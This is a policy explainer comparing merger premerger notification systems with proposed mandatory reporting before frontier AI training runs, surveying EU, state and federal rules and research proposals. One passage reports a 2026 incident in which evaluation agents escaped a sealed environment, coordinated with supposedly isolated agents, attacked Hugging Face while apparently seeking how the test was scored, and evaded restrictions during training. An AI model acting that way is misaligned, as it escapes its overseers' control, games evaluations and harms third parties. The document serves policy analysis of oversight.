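# What merger filing systems teach about mandatory reporting before frontier AI training runs

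## What is a merger filing, and why might it be a model for AI training runs?

A merger filing, also called premerger notification, is a report that companies must give a competition authority before one of them buys or merges with another. In the United States, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (the HSR Act) requires companies planning a large deal to report it to both the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. They must then wait a set period before closing the deal, while officials decide whether to object. The European Union and many other jurisdictions have their own systems, and Australia made notification mandatory only in 2026.

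Some researchers and lawmakers want a similar duty for companies that build advanced AI. A developer would tell a government about its largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, before starting them. Such a report is a pre-training report. (The name has nothing to do with "pretraining", the developers' own word for the first and largest stage of a run.)

### Midnight mergers

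Section 7 of the Clayton Act has prohibited anticompetitive mergers in the United States since 1914, and Congress strengthened it in 1950. But before the 1976 law, the government had no reliable way to learn of mergers in time to stop them. Thomas Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* quotes Senator Philip Hart, a sponsor of that law, complaining that the agencies could learn of pending deals only from the general and trade press. Companies took advantage of this through "midnight mergers", closing suspect deals quickly and quietly in the hope that the two businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone objected.

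The most prominent case in the debates in Congress was that of El Paso Natural Gas, the sole supplier of gas to customers in California. El Paso bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which had surplus gas and wanted to sell it in California. The Justice Department sued, and after seven years of litigation the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up its purchase "without delay". Giving it up took another ten years. By one estimate, El Paso made $10 million in profit for every year it kept the illegally acquired company.

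Baer (1996), who then headed the FTC's Bureau of Competition, argued in a speech for the law's twentieth anniversary that El Paso was typical. Between 1956 and 1971 the government challenged 167 mergers but asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that freezes a deal while the case proceeds, in only 50 cases. Baer infers that the government learned of close to 70% of the problem mergers too late. That is a generous reading, since an agency may have other reasons for not seeking an injunction, such as a weak case. The evidence on remedies is stronger. The economist Kenneth Elzinga studied the outcomes of government merger challenges and judged the relief "unsuccessful" or "deficient" in 90% of his cases. He found only four successes, and in three of those the government had stopped the merger before it closed. Over roughly the same period the government won about 90% of its merger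 cases, so it could usually prove that a merger was illegal but could seldom do much about it afterward.

Firms must file before a merger closes because a completed merger is hard to undo. Antitrust lawyers compare it to unscrambling eggs. Once a deal closes, the buyer starts to sell or replace the other firm's equipment, retire its trademarks, and move or dismiss its staff. After a few years there may be no separate company left for a court to restore.

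In 1969, before Congress acted, the FTC set up its own merger notification program, but it had no authority to make companies wait. A company could report a deal and close it while the staff were still reviewing it, and it had no reason to answer their questions quickly. Baer calls the program inadequate. He was praising the law that replaced it, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but the weakness he describes follows from the companies' incentives. The 1969 program matters as much as the 1976 Act for anyone designing a reporting duty for AI, because it tested notice without a waiting period.

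The HSR Act added the waiting period and a power to demand more documents. Baer compares El Paso with a 1995 gas case in which Questar, the only company carrying gas to Salt Lake City, agreed to buy half of the one pipeline that might have competed with it. This time the FTC could investigate before the deal closed. It found evidence that the threat of competition was already lowering prices and voted to go to court, and the companies dropped the deal, all within months.

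### One deal through the American system

Suppose that in 2026 a manufacturer with $2 billion in annual sales agrees to buy a rival with sales of $90 million for $300 million. Whether they must file depends first on the price. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) sets the lowest threshold at $133.9 million from February 17, 2026. This threshold began at $50 million, and the FTC adjusts it every year in line with the size of the economy. For deals between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, broadly, one company must also have sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies doesn't matter. This deal meets both tests and no exemption applies, so the buyer and seller must each file.

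*Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process* (Collins, 2026), a set of lectures for law students at Georgetown, follows such a deal from signing to outcome. On the form, the companies must provide the purchase agreement, annual reports, revenues by industry and details of who owns what. They must also include any studies their officers or directors received about the deal's effect on markets and competition. They do not have to define their market, calculate their share of it or defend the deal. (A longer form applied from February 2025 until a federal court in Texas struck it down a year later. In March 2026 the agencies issued a *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) to help them decide what to change.) The buyer pays a $110,000 fee for a deal of this size.

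A waiting period then begins, normally 30 days. The companies may not close the deal during it, and the buyer may not start running the target's business early, a violation antitrust lawyers call gun-jumping. A breach can cost $53,088 a day. If the agencies do nothing, the companies can close when the period ends, and the agencies can also end it early. If one of the agencies has concerns, it issues a second request, a demand for far more documents and data. The wait then lasts until 30 days after both companies have complied, which in practice adds months.

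Even at the end of this process, the agency cannot forbid the deal itself. It has to persuade a federal court to block it. Many disputes never get that far because the companies agree to sell part of the business or abandon the deal. But their willingness to settle depends on what they think a judge would do.

Collins emphasizes that the end of the waiting period is not a ruling on whether a merger is legal. A deal that has gone through HSR review gains no immunity, and the agencies can still challenge it later. They can also challenge deals that were exempt or too small to report. The filing rules require companies to tell the government in time, while Section 7 of the Clayton Act determines whether the merger is legal. A company that takes control of its target before the waiting period ends therefore owes a penalty even if the merger does no harm to competition. If pre-training reports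 followed the same pattern, neither a report nor the government's silence after receiving it would certify that a model is safe.

### The European alternative

Under the European Union's Merger Regulation, a deal large enough for the European Commission to review may not close until the Commission has cleared it. The Commission can clear a deal, clear it with conditions or prohibit it, all without a judge's consent. Companies that disagree must therefore take the Commission to court, rather than the Commission having to sue them.

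Both systems make companies wait, but the outcome can differ when the authority has doubts it cannot quite prove. In the United States, the companies can complete the deal once the waiting period ends, unless the government wins an injunction. In the EU, they cannot complete it until the Commission decides. The Commission works to deadlines, however, and if it misses the last one, the law treats the deal as cleared, so officials cannot block a merger by failing to act. The EU system is an approval regime, meaning that an activity stays forbidden until an authority allows it.

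### Training runs, compute and FLOP

The AI models discussed here consist of very large sets of numbers, called parameters or "weights". A training run is the computation that produces those numbers from data. Computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model does well at the tasks its developer has set. The largest runs last for months and use a large share of a company's computing power.

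Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. Many laws and proposals single out runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but they differ over what to count. *The FRONTIER Act*, a bill from Rep. Trahan's office, counts the original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training a model further.

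Compute is an attractive basis for advance reporting because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out, a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. A developer planning a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens therefore knows before training starts that it can expect to use about 10²⁶ FLOP. The same report warns that compute predicts risk poorly and suggests using it, if at all, as an easy first filter to find developers who deserve a closer look. The HSR Act uses the price of a merger in much the same way, with a threshold of $133.9 million that picks out deals officials should hear about, whether or not those deals would harm competition.

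### Why report before training?

The argument for requiring a report well before release is that a model can matter a great deal before the public sees it. Its developer may use it inside the company, someone may steal it by copying the file that holds its weights, or it may do damage during testing. Inspecting a model just before release would allow a finished product to be tested, but any of these things could already have happened by then.

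Belfield's case rests mainly on timing. Developers often don't learn what a model can do until they have trained it, or even until customers are using it, and by then a dangerous model may already have been stolen. When he wrote in September 2024, no company had reached the third of the think tank RAND's five security levels, at which a developer could probably keep out criminal gangs. Better security helps only if it is in place before there is a model to steal, which is an argument for asking developers about it before the run.

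*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, 2025) adds that reporting a run in advance would help others prepare. Outside testers could plan their work if they knew when the run would end, and national cyber agencies could help protect the data center. Officials could also check a developer's figures against one another, because the length of the run, the compute, the amount of data and the model's expected abilities should be consistent. Belfield thinks the burden would be light, since a company about to spend heavily on a run has already worked out these details. He is more concerned that rivals could learn about costs and release dates, so he would share the sensitive parts only with governments.

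Another difficulty is that much of a pre-training report would be a forecast, while a merger filing consists mostly of documents that already exist, such as a signed contract, accounts and memos to the board. Belfield partly concedes this when he says that training can bring surprises.

An incident in July 2026 illustrates the argument about timing. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, in what was meant to be a sealed environment. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. AI agents, which are models set up to carry out tasks on their own, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the nonprofit evaluator METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*,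 spending six days on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking for information on how the test was scored.

OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that the model behind most of the activity was an internal research prototype it did not intend to release. This matters for a reporting duty because a rule that applied only before release would not have covered the model, however strict its tests. OpenAI also described earlier episodes, in May, in which agents tried to get around their restrictions during training, and some succeeded.

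This is good evidence that a model can cause harm outside the company before any release, but much weaker evidence that a pre-training report would have prevented the harm. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports as a main finding that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking anyone. The company noticed suspicious activity on July 19, six days after the intrusion ended. Its monitoring had raised an alarm in late June, but the on-call staff had advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A developer can report only what it knows or expects, and OpenAI did not expect this. At most, a report could have told officials that a highly capable model was coming and how the company planned to contain it, giving them a chance to ask whether the containment was good enough.

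### Notice only, notice and wait, approval

A government that wants to hear about training runs in advance can choose from three increasingly strict rules, all of which governments have tried for mergers. Under notice only, the developer reports the run and may begin at once. Under notice and wait, it reports the run, waits for a fixed time, and may then begin unless the government has stopped it. Under approval, it may not begin until the government agrees.

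| Rung | When the firm may go ahead | What it takes to stop the firm | Example from merger control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | As soon as it has reported | The government must catch up with a deal that may already have closed | The FTC's program of 1969 |
| Notice and wait | When the waiting period ends | The government must win an injunction in court | The HSR Act |
| Approval | When the authority clears the deal | The authority refuses, and the firm must go to court | The EU Merger Regulation |

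Belfield also proposes a series of steps. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and in time perhaps need permission. His middle step requires a fuller report, where the HSR Act requires a delay. These requirements are separate, since a developer could submit a long safety analysis and start training the same afternoon, or file two pages and wait a month. The experience of 1969 suggests that a fuller report is worth little if officials have no time to read it.

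Current proposals differ in how much control they give the government. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes an approval system in which a developer would file a Training Authorization Application giving the model's design, its training data and the exact number of operations planned. A blueprint published by the advocacy group ARI in August 2026 combines confidential disclosure to the federal government with a power to go to court to halt a system's development, which is close to how the United States divides merger cases between agencies and courts. OpenAI's plan uses a kind of waiting period but applies it at release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains that under this plan the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, would have to evaluate each model before release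 but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute objects that such a safeguard is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to finish on time. The same objection applies to any system that lets the filer proceed when the government doesn't respond in time, including the HSR Act.

### Two separate literatures

No one appears to have published a long comparison of pre-training reports with merger filings. Writers on AI have mostly compared AI regulation with the regulation of medicines and nuclear power. *Certified Safe* draws on earlier work about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs in the United States. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that researchers register risky projects in advance, and cites clinical trials and the ethics boards that review research on human subjects. Belfield prefers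 the nuclear comparison because frontier training, like nuclear energy, needs huge, expensive facilities that are hard to hide, and depends on supplies from very few firms.

These comparisons are reasonable, but writers who start from them tend to see notification as a first step toward permission, because a drug company needs permission to sell a drug and a utility needs a license to run a reactor. A notice-and-wait system can evidently last without becoming one that requires permission. The HSR Act has operated since 1978, and the government still has to go to court to block a merger.

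Merger control also provides many more cases to study than AI yet can. American companies reported 861 deals in fiscal year 1979 and 3,087 in 1996. Belfield expects only a handful of companies to carry out frontier training runs, each once or twice a year. Evidence on how firms behave around a threshold or deadline therefore has to come from antitrust, though ideas about what a developer could usefully report have to come from work on AI.

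## What must AI developers report today, and what have lawmakers and researchers proposed?

No American law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to tell a government about a large training run before starting it. Duties under state laws mostly apply to the release of a model, to accidents, or to the company as a whole. European Union law comes closest, because a developer must notify the European Commission once it knows that a model will pass a compute threshold, and it often knows this before training begins. But the EU rule has no waiting period. Several bills in Congress would let officials block a dangerous model. The one with the most detailed public text, the FRONTIER Act, would also let them suspend a model's development, but it would not require developers to announce individual runs.

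### The first federal duty, 2023 to 2025

The United States briefly had a rule that covered planned training. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defense. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect continuing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report ongoing and planned training, the security around it, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

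In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have made these reports routine. Every quarter, a company would have told the department's Bureau of Industry and Security whether it was carrying out a run above the threshold or planned one within six months. The bureau would have replied with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Training could continue throughout, so the rule required only notice. A company that planned and began a run between two quarterly reports would have reported it only after it started, though few companies could organize a run of that size so quickly.

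President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce never made the rule final. A duty that rests on an executive order lasts only as long as the president wants it, whereas the HSR Act is a statute and has lasted through changes in antitrust policy under eight presidents. Opinion in the industry and in Washington had also changed. OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The federal government later opposed the states' attempts to regulate such models.

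In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to write a safety protocol and send a copy to the state attorney general before they began training a covered model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause across the EU. The usual American threshold is ten times as high. Article 52 requires the model's provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the EU threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met".

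Those last words extend the duty to the planning stage. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble explains that developers allocate compute well in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the Commission went further, saying that it expects a provider to estimate the total compute before the main run starts and to notify it if the estimate is above the threshold. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the law, and the EU's courts could interpret it differently.

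Even on the Commission's reading, a developer may start training before it notifies. Suppose a developer decides on March 1 to begin a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on April 1. It must notify by March 15, two weeks before the run starts. If it decides on March 25 instead, it has until April 8, a week after the run starts. A merging company, by contrast, may not close its deal until it has filed and waited.

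The notice can be short. It must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which in practice means an estimate of compute. The provider may also argue in the notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative.

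Article 52 does not require developers to say how they will contain the model or what they expect it to do. Some of that information comes later, under other rules. Providers of these models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promised to have a safety framework ready within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and to give its AI Office a report on each model by the time it reaches the market.

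The Commission cannot use Article 52 to stop a training run. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Since then it has also been able to make them restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this power applies to what they offer on the market. The Commission therefore has an approval system for mergers but only a notification rule for training runs.

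A developer that trained a model purely for internal use could argue that it owes no notice, because the Act defines a "provider" as, roughly, a company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The internal OpenAI prototype behind most of the July 2026 intrusion is the kind of model that could be exempt under this reading. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly concerned delays to the rules for high-risk AI systems and did not change Article 52.

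### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have enacted frontier-model laws that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, covers companies that have trained a frontier model or started to train one. A company does not have to tell anyone that it has started a training run, but it must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

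One duty in SB 53 covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Officials could learn of an unreleased model this way, but only after the company had trained it and started using it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315, enacted in 2026, follow California's pattern with some changes. Both shorten the normal deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the state laws with a federal draft. Both also raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California, and Illinois adds independent audits. Large developers in New York and Illinois must keep a current filing with a state agency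 about their ownership and business. An antitrust agency with equivalent information would know which companies might merge, but not whether any of them planned to.

These rules require only notice, and they are weaker than the FTC's 1969 program, which aimed to tell officials about a deal before it closed. A developer can satisfy SB 53 by posting its transparency report at the same time as it releases the model.

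### Voluntary review in Washington

After 2025 the federal government moved toward reviewing models just before release. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary framework under which certain frontier developers share models with the government before releasing them to the public, so officials can assess risks to national security and cybersecurity.

The Trump administration's pre-release review may be less voluntary in practice than it is in law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new bill that would require approval before release as, in effect, a formal version of what the administration already does. If that is right, large developers now treat the review as a clearance they need, although no statute would let the government punish a company for skipping it.

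Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary safety commitments. In October, the federal task force on AI, which the president calls the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December, it gave the companies until the end of the month to hire outside auditors. They also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). An auditor inside a company might well hear about its next training run, but none of these deadlines is for reporting a run to the government.

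### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have required developers to publish a report when they deployed a model and to tell CAISI about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Licensed private auditors would have checked large developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office also describes a three-year ban on state laws aimed at the development of AI models. The draft would not have required a filing before training.

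In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a tougher bill, H.R. 9925, which has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
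|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report by the time of release; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Register every year; publish a safety framework and have it audited; report every three months on risks from internal use |
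| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a licensed verification organization that assesses its safety measures at least every six months |

The registration requirement most resembles a pre-training report. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" without a current disclosure statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Because this covers development, an unregistered company could not lawfully train a frontier model. But the statement includes only the company's names and addresses, its main owners and the people officials should contact. It does not have to describe planned runs, compute, data or security, and one statement covers every run the company starts that year.

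A wealthy newcomer could also register up to three months after starting its first frontier training run. Once the law has been in place for a year, a company must register within 90 days of first qualifying as a large developer, and it cannot qualify until it has started training a frontier model. The penalty for developing a model without a statement is $10,000 a day, less than a fifth of the maximum daily penalty for closing a merger early.

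The bill's emergency powers are much stronger. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only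 with a new finding. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

Unlike the HSR Act, the FRONTIER Act would not delay anything automatically. But an order from the Secretary would bind the developer immediately, without a judge's approval. To lift it, the developer would have to go to court or seek a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. A company whose merger the European Commission has prohibited is in a similar position.

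The bill's weak point is that it would not require developers to tell the Secretary when a training run is planned or under way, even though an order can cover one. The Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, the quarterly summaries or, for very large developers, the verification organizations. These organizations could matter a good deal because they would have access to a company's records and staff, would set the frequency of their reports partly by the risks of its development work, and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. But a company that had spent $2 billion on AI would not have to hire such an organization.

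By December, Trahan had released a revised version of the July bill. Hashim and colleagues report that it would preserve stronger state laws, which the July bill would have overridden, and that it contains no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor, though Trahan said they were still talking.

### Other bills, and the move toward control of release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers could not deploy such a model without taking part in the program, and they would have to hand over its code, weights and training data on request. Congress has not passed the bill.

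In September 2026, senior senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in federal court. The senators had published no text, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also gain the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. This power would work somewhat like a second request without a first filing, since officials would have to know what to ask about. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).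 In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework, which includes a role for federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

Under Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked that same month, the government could block a model only for risks on the scale of those in the FRONTIER Act, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers could pay, would periodically examine companies and models. If they found such a risk to be imminent, they would have 72 hours to tell the department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim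 (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is now. Anthropic promised changes after similar complaints from safety advocates, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

Two stronger bills followed within weeks. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft soon afterward. The outline combines safety frameworks and incident reports with emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment.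 The July intrusion exposed a gap in rules that apply only at release, and testing before internal use would close part of it.

The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models." A limit on compute would restrict a training run before it began, which a notice alone could not do. Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months.

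Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organizations would carry out the checks.

### What researchers would put in the report

Researchers have written more than legislators about what a developer could say before a run. The fullest list is in Belfield's paper of January 2025 on information sharing. It starts from the commitments that 16 AI companies made in connection with the Seoul summit in May 2024, to assess risks "before and during training" where appropriate, and to share with trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details they could not publish. Belfield suggests that a company could report:

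- when it expects training to begin and end
- how much compute it expects to use
- what data it will train on
- what capabilities it expects, what risks these could bring, and whether the model will approach any of the company's own danger thresholds
- how it will monitor the model's progress during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and what powers it
- what physical, personnel and computer security is in place
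- which internal and external teams will test the model, and with how much time and support

About half of these items are facts or commitments that exist before the run. Officials could visit the data center, inspect its security and ask the named testers whether they had agreed to the work. The end date, the compute and the expected capabilities are forecasts. The compute forecast should be fairly good, because the company has to reserve the chips. Officials would most want the capabilities forecast, but it is the least reliable item.

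The existing rules cover little of this list. An Article 52 notice only has to contain the compute estimate. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have covered planned training, security and test results. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement contains nothing on the list. A closer copy of the merger form would also require the papers that executives read when they approved the run, which Belfield's list leaves out. Developers presumably write such papers before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

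In July 2025, Belfield set out a path from notice to permission whose middle step is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. Nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a safety case written at that point would have to rest on the company's security, its plans for testing partway through training, and the results that would make it stop. Belfield also suggests that data centers report how customers use them, which would give officials a second source for the compute figure.

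Other proposals, like *Certified Safe*, would require permission first. ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, proposed in *A Narrow Path* (2024) that developers obtain a license before training powerful models. As in merger control, the difference between notice and permission matters most when officials are unsure. Officials would often be unsure because capabilities are the hardest thing to forecast, so this difference would decide many cases.

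### Reports before training and control at release

The table shows the status of each measure in December 2026. "Wait" means what the developer must postpone, which is usually a model's release and rarely its training.

| Measure | Trigger | When the developer reports | What, and to whom | Wait, and rung | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule | Run above 10²⁶, current or planned | Quarterly | Training plans, security, test results; Commerce | None: notice only | Order revoked; rule never final |
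| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model above 10²⁵ | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing it will be met | Compute estimate; European Commission | None: notice only | In force |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ | By release; after incidents; regularly on internal use | Risk assessments; the public and a state office | None: notice only | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Model above 10²⁶ | By release; within 72 hours of incidents | As in California, plus ownership filings; state agencies | None: notice only | Enacted; New York's applies from January 2027 |
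| Order 14409 | Certain frontier developers, if willing | Before public release | The model itself; federal government | Voluntary review | In effect |
| S. 2938 | Model above 10²⁶ | Before release | Test access, and code and weights on request; Energy Department | No release without taking part: close to approval | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Model above 10²⁶ | By release; within 15 days of incidents | Risk assessments, incidents; the public and CAISI | None: notice only | Draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
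| FRONTIER Act, July text | Model above 10²⁶, with three tiers | Yearly registration; by release; after incidents | Ownership, risks, incidents; Commerce | None unless the Secretary issues an order: notice only, plus emergency powers | In committee; revised version released |
| Senate negotiations | Most advanced models | When the commerce secretary asks | Proof of reasonable steps; Commerce | Government could block release | Stalled in September; no text published |
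| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Periodic outside evaluation | Evaluators report imminent risks; Commerce | None unless the government blocks the model | Anthropic revising it |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Before internal or external deployment | Access for government testers; CAISI | Testing first, and the Secretary may block release: close to approval | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Before release | Independent checks; new Commerce regulator | Until the regulator agrees: approval | Introduced December 3 |
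| Belfield's list | Planned frontier run | Before training | The eight items above; home government | None at first: notice only | Research proposal |
| *Certified Safe*, ControlAI | Planned run of a powerful model | Before training | License application; regulator | Until the regulator agrees: approval | Proposals |

None of these measures requires developers to give notice of a training run and wait before starting it, as the HSR Act does for mergers. Lawmakers have become more willing to control the release of models, and some would now let officials interrupt development in an emergency. But they have proposed less reporting before a training run starts than the Commerce Department did in 2024.

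A short amendment to the FRONTIER Act could add planned frontier training runs to the required contents of a large developer's disclosure statement. The developer must already renew that statement whenever the information in it changes materially, so it would have to file again for each new plan. The existing ban on developing a model without a current statement would apply to any run the developer left out. Congress would also have to add a waiting period to guarantee officials time to read the filing before training began.

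## Does having to notify change what firms do?

Merger filing requirements change what companies do. In 2001 a new law excused many smaller American deals from filing. Investigations of those deals almost stopped, and companies bought more of their competitors. Under the old rules, companies would apparently have dropped most of these extra purchases because they expected the government to block them. A reporting duty for AI could discourage dangerous training runs in the same way, but only if developers expected officials to act on some of the reports.

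### The 2001 threshold change

Until February 2001, American companies had to report most deals worth $15 million or more. Congress had never adjusted that figure for inflation, so it covered a larger share of deals every year. A law passed in 2000 then raised the threshold to $50 million.

Companies reported more than 4,500 deals in fiscal year 2000, about 2,250 in 2001 and just over 1,100 in 2002, according to a Department of Justice speech from the end of that period. The new threshold explains only part of the fall, because the merger boom of the late 1990s was also ending.

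*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) uses a difference-in-differences method to separate the effect of the new threshold from that of the recession, drawing on more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011. It compares "newly exempt" deals, which were large enough to need a filing before 2001 but not afterward, with "never-exempt" deals, which were large enough to need one throughout. A recession should affect both groups, but the new threshold changed the rules only for the newly exempt. If the trend changed in 2001 for the newly exempt deals but not for the larger ones, the threshold is the likely reason.

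Wollmann then added a second comparison, between mergers of rivals and other mergers. He counted two companies as rivals if they had the same four-digit industry code. Antitrust law is mostly concerned with rivals, so if fear of the law had been holding companies back, its removal should have affected rivals most. The full calculation is:

extra rival deals = (R₁ − N₁) − (R₂ − N₂)

R₁ is the change after 2001 in the yearly number of newly exempt deals between rivals, and N₁ is the change for newly exempt deals between non-rivals. R₂ and N₂ are the same changes for never-exempt deals. If R₁ were 40, N₁ were −10, and R₂ and N₂ were both −20, the estimate would be 50 extra deals a year.

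Investigations of deals newly exempt from notification fell to almost zero, and mergers between rivals rose sharply. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann's 2023 follow-up, estimates that notifications fell by 70% and investigations by 90%. There were an estimated 324 extra mergers between rivals a year, about a tenth of all mergers in an average year of the sample. Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018) calculates that the companies bought in those extra deals had combined sales of about $53 billion over ten years. That is about 0.25% of a single year's revenue in the sectors he studied, so any harm would have to be concentrated in particular markets.

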